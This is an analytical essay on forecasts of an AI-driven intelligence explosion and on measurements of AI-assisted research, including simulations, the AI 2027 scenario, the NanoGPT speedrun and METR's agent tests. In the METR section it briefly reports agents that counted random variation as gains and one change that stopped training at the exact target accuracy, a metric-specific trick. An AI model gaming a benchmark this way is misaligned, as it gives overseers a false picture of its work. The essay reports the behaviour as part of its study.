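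### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025) use ranges in place of a single best guess in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while the number of chips stays fixed. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or to understand what the AI systems have done.

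The results depend mainly on the initial speed-up, the returns parameter r, and the distance to a ceiling on software efficiency.

For the initial speed-up in software progress, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence is a survey of five researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress and chips for the other half, so software would have to improve ten times as fast to produce a fivefold speed-up on its own. Asking the same researchers to estimate each source of speed-up separately raised the mean to 14, nearly three times as high, or 28 for software alone.

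For r they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With these values, progress has about a 60 per cent chance of accelerating further after the initial jump. They allow for limited computing power by assuming that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is 1.

They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first system that fully automates research. If training that system took 10^28 calculations, training efficiency could improve by about four orders of magnitude before it matched the efficiency of human learning. The rest of the range comes largely from guesses about how far AI could surpass human learning, for example with better data. Effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat the range as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

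The simulation then calculates how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(λ(1/r − 1)).

This is the formula from Forethought's earlier work, with λ added. Here λ also reflects limited computing power. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress may therefore speed up at first, but it always slows down eventually.

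Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random inputs from these ranges and got the following probabilities.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of making it within a year | Chance of making it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been, and might be more than 10 times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI, because existing methods would have to become 30 orders of magnitude more efficient. More chips would increase progress in the simulation, while safety checks or a σ well below 1 would reduce it.

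### Changing one assumption

As an example of the formula, suppose the initial speed-up is 8, r starts at 1.2, and the ceiling is ten years of progress away. An eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a λ of about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, so at eight times that speed the first doubling takes 11 days.

Software accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of AI progress equal six years of software progress. At one doubling every three months, that is 24 doublings. By the same calculation, a ceiling ten years away is 80 doublings away. Each row of the table after the first changes only one assumption.

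| Assumption | Time to make three years of progress |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 7.5 months |
| Initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 | 2.5 years |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 8 weeks |
| r starts at 0.7 instead of 1.2 | 4.8 years |
| r starts at 2 | 3.7 months |
| Ceiling 6 years away instead of 10 | 9.3 months |
| Ceiling 16 years away | 6.9 months |

Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.7 increases the time needed for three years of progress from less than eight months to nearly five years, and the available evidence is compatible with either value. The ceiling has little effect on these times because it is well beyond three years of progress. It matters far more for ten years of progress, which is impossible if the ceiling is six years of progress away. Even if the ceiling is 16 years of progress away, ten years of progress would take more than twenty years at the starting values for speed-up and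 r. The 20 per cent chance of making ten years of progress within one year therefore comes from simulations that combine a distant ceiling with high values of r and, usually, a large initial speed-up.

### Are the inputs just guesses?

A reader of the simulation objected that it was far more detailed than the evidence behind it. One input, for example, is a 3- to 30-fold improvement from learning algorithms better than the brain's. The reader asked why this could not be 300-fold or 3-million-fold, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The reader also worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

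Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the length comes from estimating the inputs as carefully as possible. He agreed that the ceiling was especially speculative, since he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess some of the gains. He also accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he argued that an explicit model lets readers see the consequences of their own assumptions, and that ten orders of magnitude is a large gain compared with past improvements in machine learning.

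The objection is much stronger against the 20 per cent figure than the 60 per cent one, because guesses about the ceiling have little effect on a forecast of three years of progress. The 60 per cent figure still depends on uncertain estimates of r and on surveys of a few researchers. Readers who disagree with those estimates can at least substitute their own, which would be much harder if the forecast gave only its conclusion.

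### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had found no good scenarios that tried to follow the whole transition.

The team divided the path to superintelligence into milestones and gave each one a progress multiplier, the number of times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. Davidson and Houlden report that the multiplier is 5 for a superhuman coder, which matches the best human programmers but has worse judgement about research, and 417 for a superhuman researcher. The team also estimated how long human researchers would take to go from each milestone to the next without AI help. Dividing that time by the multiplier gives the calendar time.

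This example uses invented numbers and keeps the multiplier constant during each step.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 | 9.6 months |
| Superhuman researcher to a far better one | 20 years | 50 | 4.8 months |
| Far better researcher to superintelligence | 50 years | 400 | 1.5 months |

The three steps would take humans 74 years but only 16 months with AI help. The first multiplier, which is the smallest, affects the total most. Halving it to 2.5 adds almost ten months, while halving the last one adds six weeks. Forecasters can therefore be very wrong about what superintelligent researchers could do without changing the date much, as long as they are right about the first AI systems that provide a large speed-up.

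The forecasters based the early multipliers partly on surveys. The fan wiki page *ai 2027* quotes Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, as saying most researchers expected to work "somewhat faster" with many AI helpers and the same computing power. He says these small gains compound into a takeoff lasting about a year. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the team's median forecast.

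The scenario was also faster than most of the team expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought.

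### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the model the team had used to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. One version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizon and assumes that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. titotal argued that this curve had little support from theory or data, even though it largely determined the result.

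If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 10,000 minutes, or about a month of full-time work.

| Horizon at the start | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Each doubling takes five months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 31 months | 47 months |
| 1 second | 43 months | 96 months |

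With constant doubling times, an AI that can manage only one-second tasks is more than four years behind one that can manage 15-minute tasks. Shrinking doubling times reduce that gap to a year, so the forecast depends surprisingly little on what AI systems can do today.

The team's main argument for the curve was that an AI able to do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. But this infinity may be only the kind of coordinate singularity that Ord describes. The argument also doesn't establish when the faster growth begins or why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time, so titotal's criticism holds on this point.

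### The AI Futures model and its revisions

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the team's earlier models. It calculates the speed-up from separate inputs instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, which means good judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them, determines how much the company learns from them. In the model, AI systems first take over coding and then acquire better research taste than humans, and the combined effect may produce an intelligence explosion.

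The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to assuming smaller speed-ups before full automation. The invented example shows that early multipliers strongly affect the date.

Forecasts from the model have moved several times since then:

- In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team found events moving at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, coding would be fully automated in 2028.
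- A mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project made the dates slightly earlier. It defines full automation of coding as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
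- On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

The November revision mostly responded to a METR report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from the report that AI help already makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

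Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes two further forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and members of the team give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development.

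Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its report, responded to it similarly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether AI systems' help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, and a 1.7-fold speed-up shows only how much they help now.

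In December 2025 the team moved its forecast dates back by years, and in November 2026 Lifland made his about three years earlier. These forecasts are so sensitive to the early speed-ups that another large revision in either direction would not be surprising.

### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

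They give neither a date nor a probability for an intelligence explosion, though they mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Their estimate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation comes from four steps:

1. They average the estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4.
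2. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) = 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.
3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Adding up the shrinking intervals gives about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the usual concern that researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, progress would take about three years and eight months to become ten times as fast. The calculation also leaves out any initial jump in speed when AI systems take over. If progress immediately became eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, every doubling would take an eighth as long,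 and a further tenfold increase in speed would take about two months.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the 90 per cent intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three fields.

They also consider whether a shortage of training data could slow progress. Human-written text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training data where they can quickly check the results, as in mathematics, coding and much of AI research. Progress in biology may have to wait for slower, more expensive experiments.

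### A short burst instead of an explosion

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much more sceptical. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of efficiency gains. Davidson and Houlden equate that to about one year of AI progress.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could produce such a short burst. Suppose σ is 0.7, the value from American manufacturing, so that unlimited AI labour raises research effort only about fivefold. Suppose too that β is 1, so each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, and that efficiency was doubling every three months before the speed-up. With research effort held at that fivefold ceiling, the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 8 months and the second takes another 6.5 years. By the end of the first tenfold gain, efficiency is growing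 half as fast as it was before the speed-up.

The table compares these assumptions with those of the faster forecasts. The last row is the worked example, not Erdil and Barnett's own model.

| Forecast | Initial speed-up | Returns to research | Limited computing power | Distance to the ceiling | Resulting pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | 10 times | high enough to keep up the pace | included in the speed-up | at least 5 orders of magnitude | a decade of progress in a year |
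| *AI 2027* (2025) | 5 times with superhuman coders, then more | no r; uses time humans would need alone | included in the multipliers | not a main input | superintelligence in about a year |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 2 to 32 times | r from 0.4 to 3.6 | σ = 1 | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 60% chance of three years of progress in one |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | none | r about 1.4 | left out | left out | ten times as fast after 17 months |
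| Short-burst example | 5 times | β = 1, with effort capped | σ = 0.7 | none | one order of magnitude in 8 months, then 6.5 years for the next |

The faster forecasts are not independent of one another. Davidson and Houlden used the *AI 2027* team's interviews when estimating the initial speed-up, and Davidson also co-wrote the September 2026 paper. Several forecasts also rely on the same few estimates of r and on small surveys of researchers at AI companies. If those researchers overestimate how much AI systems would help them, several of these forecasts are too fast for the same reason.

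## What measurements of AI-assisted research show

Most published forecasts rely on researchers' guesses about how much AI systems would speed up their work. Some measurements can now be compared with those guesses, but they cover single steps in research far better than the whole process.

### Eighty-two records in two years

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use the same eight chips and reach the same accuracy at predicting text, but they can change the model's design and training method. METR (2026) counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 33-fold speed-up, or about 4 per cent per record. Contestants set a record every eight or nine days on average, the same rate at which Alexander's imaginary AI made its first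 discoveries.

Few of the records involved a deep idea. In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77, which together brought a 31-fold speed-up, by how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21. Record 12, for example, brought a 30 per cent speed-up by adopting a newly released software library. Deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of only about 1.5. The most influential of them was Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights during training, which companies later used on models thousands of times as large.

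Many contestants also brought in existing research. Imported ideas account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the competition for only 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an original invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The pace of records is therefore a poor guide to how often anyone makes an original discovery.

For records since January 2025, METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI system guess the effort behind every record from its code. Both contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about thirty ideas over three days, and only one worked. Each had spent only a few thousand dollars on computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But compute is less likely to be a bottleneck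 when a training run takes two minutes, so the remark does not settle the dispute over near-frontier experiments.

The cost of each 1 per cent gain stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this implies a β near zero, meaning ideas were not getting harder to find. If that held for AI research in general, the main obstacle to an explosion would disappear. But the observation covers a single doubling of speed, and METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range.

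The effort figures are also uncertain. The estimate of 1,650 hours for the entire competition excludes background work, and one contributor alone had spent about 500 further hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

### METR's test of AI agents

METR then measured how much of this work AI systems can do alone. It started six models from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let each one spend up to $10,000 over five days. To compare them with people, METR defined an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

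Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, treated random variation as improvement, and their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and made training about 1.5 per cent faster. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and made training about 1 per cent faster. At METR's estimated rate, people would make training about 4 per cent faster for $10,000. The longest horizon, $3,300, would pay for about 22 hours of a person's time.

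The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted into the competition changes worth only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. The changes that would have been rejected included stopping the training run as soon as the model reached the target accuracy, which works for this exact target and hardly anywhere else. The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the chips.

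METR concludes that agents working alone have had a minimal effect on progress in the speedrun. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could gain 1 per cent for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If they needed $10,000 for the same gain, it would rise to $14,400. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because each agent had 32 chips available all the time. METR thinks a better set-up would make the agents cheaper but would probably not help them find much more. The test did not cover people working with AI help, who might do better than either people or agents alone.

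It also missed the newest models, because Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all came out too late, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The AI company Prime Intellect has tested these three on a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants may change little except how training adjusts the weights, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins. The table shows some results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

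| | Training steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

The newer models are clearly better at this task, but the runs differed in length and cost, so the table is only a rough ranking. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. Opus and a second agent together used about 10,000 runs over two weeks. The human record has since fallen by 390 steps, but nobody has measured how much AI help contributed to that.

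### Easy and hard finds

Why can an agent beat people on a small budget and lose to them on a large one? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower and can reach the whole tree. If x is spending on people and y is spending on agents, the share of apples left is

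h × e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − h) × e^(−ux),

where h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and u and v are how quickly people and robots find apples for a given amount of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose robots can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them five times as fast as people do for the same money (h = 0.4, u = 1, v = 5).

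| Amount spent | Picked by robots alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 22% |
| 0.44 | 36% | 36% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 40% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is 0.44, where one robot and one person each harvest 36 per cent. Spending another 0.44 on a second robot raises the harvest only to 40 per cent, while spending it on a second person raises the harvest to 59 per cent.

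A sensible owner would spend about 0.2 on robots and everything after that on people. The robots would pick a quarter of the apples for that amount, which would cost 0.29 with people alone. People would then pick the remaining apples at the same percentage rate as if the robots had never been there. In this model, a new AI system brings a one-time jump in progress, while most models of an intelligence explosion assume a lasting increase in speed. The next AI system can reach higher and brings another jump. If new systems come out often enough, the jumps could look like smooth growth.

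The model can also produce an explosion if the apples that robots pick make the next robots taller. Suppose every 1 per cent of the apples adds 2 centimetres to the next robot's reach. If each extra centimetre brings 0.6 per cent more of the apples within reach, a gain of 2 centimetres leads to a gain of 2.4 centimetres in the next generation, and the gains keep growing. If each centimetre brings only 0.4 per cent, the next gain is 1.6 centimetres and the process fades. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just beyond the current robots' reach, and nobody knows the equivalent number for AI research.

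The results of two tests fit the model well. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold by April 2026. Yet Opus 4.8, a later model, achieved a speed-up of only 1.5 per cent in METR's test. Anthropic's code evidently has plenty of easy improvements, since a skilled person can make it four times as fast in four to eight hours. By record 78 of the speedrun, people and a few AI agents had already found most of the easy improvements.

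The robots in the table soon stop finding anything, but the newer models in METR's test kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 removed 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Returns fell steeply in both tests, but neither shows a fixed limit to what the agents could reach.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that in March 2026 an agent could advance a well-studied problem by about as much as a professional could in a week, though elsewhere in the same essay they say about a month. They also collect examples of agents improving on the best human work. In one, an agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together these made training roughly 11 per cent faster. Karpathy considered the improvements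 real but not yet groundbreaking research.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Improvements of this kind could still add up to self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how close AI research is to that point. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 is one unit above Claude Opus 4.7 on this scale.

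The calculation follows one extra unit of capability round the loop:

1. A model that is one unit better raises research effort by some percentage, which is the unknown.
2. The return to research, r, is about 1, so algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about the same percentage.
3. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, raises capability by 6.5 units, so a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 units.

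The loop sustains itself if one extra unit leads to at least one more. For that to happen, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5) more productive.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and is 16 units lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, so they took the starting speed-up as zero. By spring 2026, researchers at Anthropic were estimating that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 units, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent per unit. The strength of the loop is then

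1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6,

where self-sustaining acceleration needs 1.

A loop of this strength would still make progress considerably faster. An extra unit of capability, for example from a larger training run, would lead to about 0.6 more units, then a further 0.3, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.3 units. But progress would not keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### The weakest numbers in the calculation

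The fourfold productivity gain is the least reliable input. It is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They chose it to show that even a generous figure stays below the threshold. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

The figure also describes people's work, but the calculation needs the increase in total research effort, which includes experiments. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI help made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which is closer to the right quantity. Over 16 units, that estimate would give an increase of about 3 per cent per unit and a loop strength near 0.2.

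An average over 16 units can also hide a recent increase. If the first eight units had brought no gain and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The table shows how much the result changes when one assumption is changed.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per unit | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, spread over 16 units | 9% | 0.56 |
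| Twofold gain | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain, but only in the third of research effort that comes from people | 3% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold gain, all of it in the last 8 units | 19% | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 0.24 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 1.18 |

The growth rate of 1.6 comes from the speedrun's history. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach used the falling cost of training a model of fixed size on fixed data. This measure leaves out gains that appear only in larger models or with better data.

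The tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the other inputs. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 6.5 ECI units for each factor of e, that growth would add about 10 units a year, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would add another 15, bringing the total to about 25. The best ECI score has recently risen by only about 15 units a year, which is much closer to the total of about 17 that threefold growth in efficiency would give.

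Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the first step without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. Earlier research on the trade-off between better models and more copies of a model implies that one extra ECI unit has the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The increase in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. At the upper end of the range, this share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At the lower end, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. But the research on this trade-off dates from 2023, before AI agents could do much research, and laboratories do not publish the spending share.

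Despite the low result, Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. They argue that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could write little useful code. Two of them later called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution is fair, because two of the six rows in the table are above 1. But both rows depend on a fourfold gain that is probably too high, so a value below 1 looks more likely for the period they studied.

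### What the laboratories report

By May 2026, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a March 2026 poll, 130 staff on Anthropic's research teams estimated a fourfold productivity gain, though the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which it considers people's main remaining advantage. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time by April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments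 when people had chosen badly, these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though it depends on one AI system's judgement of another.

In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the performance that imperfect supervision loses, in about a week of work. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so they made much less progress on the real problem than on the measurable version.

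OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI is now working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

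The company also reported 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends three days on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in that time.

Spending on agents has grown even faster. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This allows a rough check on the spending share in the previous calculation. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed, a researcher costs $1,200 a day, twice as much as the agents. If wages were a third of research spending before agents, as estimates for AI companies suggest, agents would now account for about a seventh of the total,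 far below the half or more that the threshold requires. OpenAI's researchers probably earn more than $150 an hour, which would lower the share, but a few very heavy users could raise it.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes the acceleration seriously enough to want AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Pachocki has seen far more of the evidence than outsiders. But the published figures mostly measure what goes into research, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much faster discoveries come.

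### Why more code does not mean more breakthroughs

The typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The amount of code added would be an even worse measure of breakthroughs, because the size of a code change has little to do with its value.

In the speedrun, record 43 changed a single line and made training 1.3 per cent faster. Record 46 was also a fairly small change, but it took 40 hours of reading and experiments and made training 2 per cent faster. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of its program for a total gain of about 1 per cent.

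AI systems also do coding work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but it would be wrong to count them as four years of progress in AI research, because no one would have spent four years on them.

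Even when the extra code is what researchers need, the rest of their work limits the gain. If a researcher spends 40 per cent of the day writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the day's work still takes 65 per cent as long as before, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast overall. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where people now cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

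Anthropic replies that AI research seldom depends on flashes of insight. It says that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that between them researchers mostly scale things up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. The speedrun partly supports this, since shallow and moderate changes brought most of its gains. But many of those changes applied deeper research from elsewhere, and agents that only made such changes would eventually run out of new research to apply.

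### Has capability growth sped up in 2026?

If AI help were making research much faster, AI systems should eventually improve faster too. Their improvement sped up once, in April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90 per cent faster, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. It came almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so such agents cannot have caused it.

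Scores since then show no clear second acceleration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is 13 units in nine and a half months, or about 16 a year, compared with about 15 a year since the 2024 change.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and each factor of e adds 6.5 units, better algorithms account for about 7 of the 15 units. Doubling the speed of software progress for the whole year would have raised the total to about 22. The observed 16 makes a doubling look unlikely, but Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4. If Astra's score is equally uncertain, the two scores are compatible with about 10 to 23 units a year, which includes 22. A speed-up that grew over the year to 1.7 times, the estimate for Anthropic, would be even harder to detect.

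METR's time horizon cannot settle the question either. Its growth sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, and Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. But because its test had too few longer tasks, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which does not show whether the latest doubling came early or late.

Faster research might also improve some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter in the rest of the economy. AI systems could improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as making a program run faster, but slowly at messier work. An index that averages many kinds of task would then show only part of the acceleration.

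Capability scores also lag behind research. An algorithm that an agent discovers raises the index only after a company has tested it, trained a model with it and released that model. Much of the increase in OpenAI's spending on agents came in July and August 2026, too late for most of the resulting work to affect September's scores.
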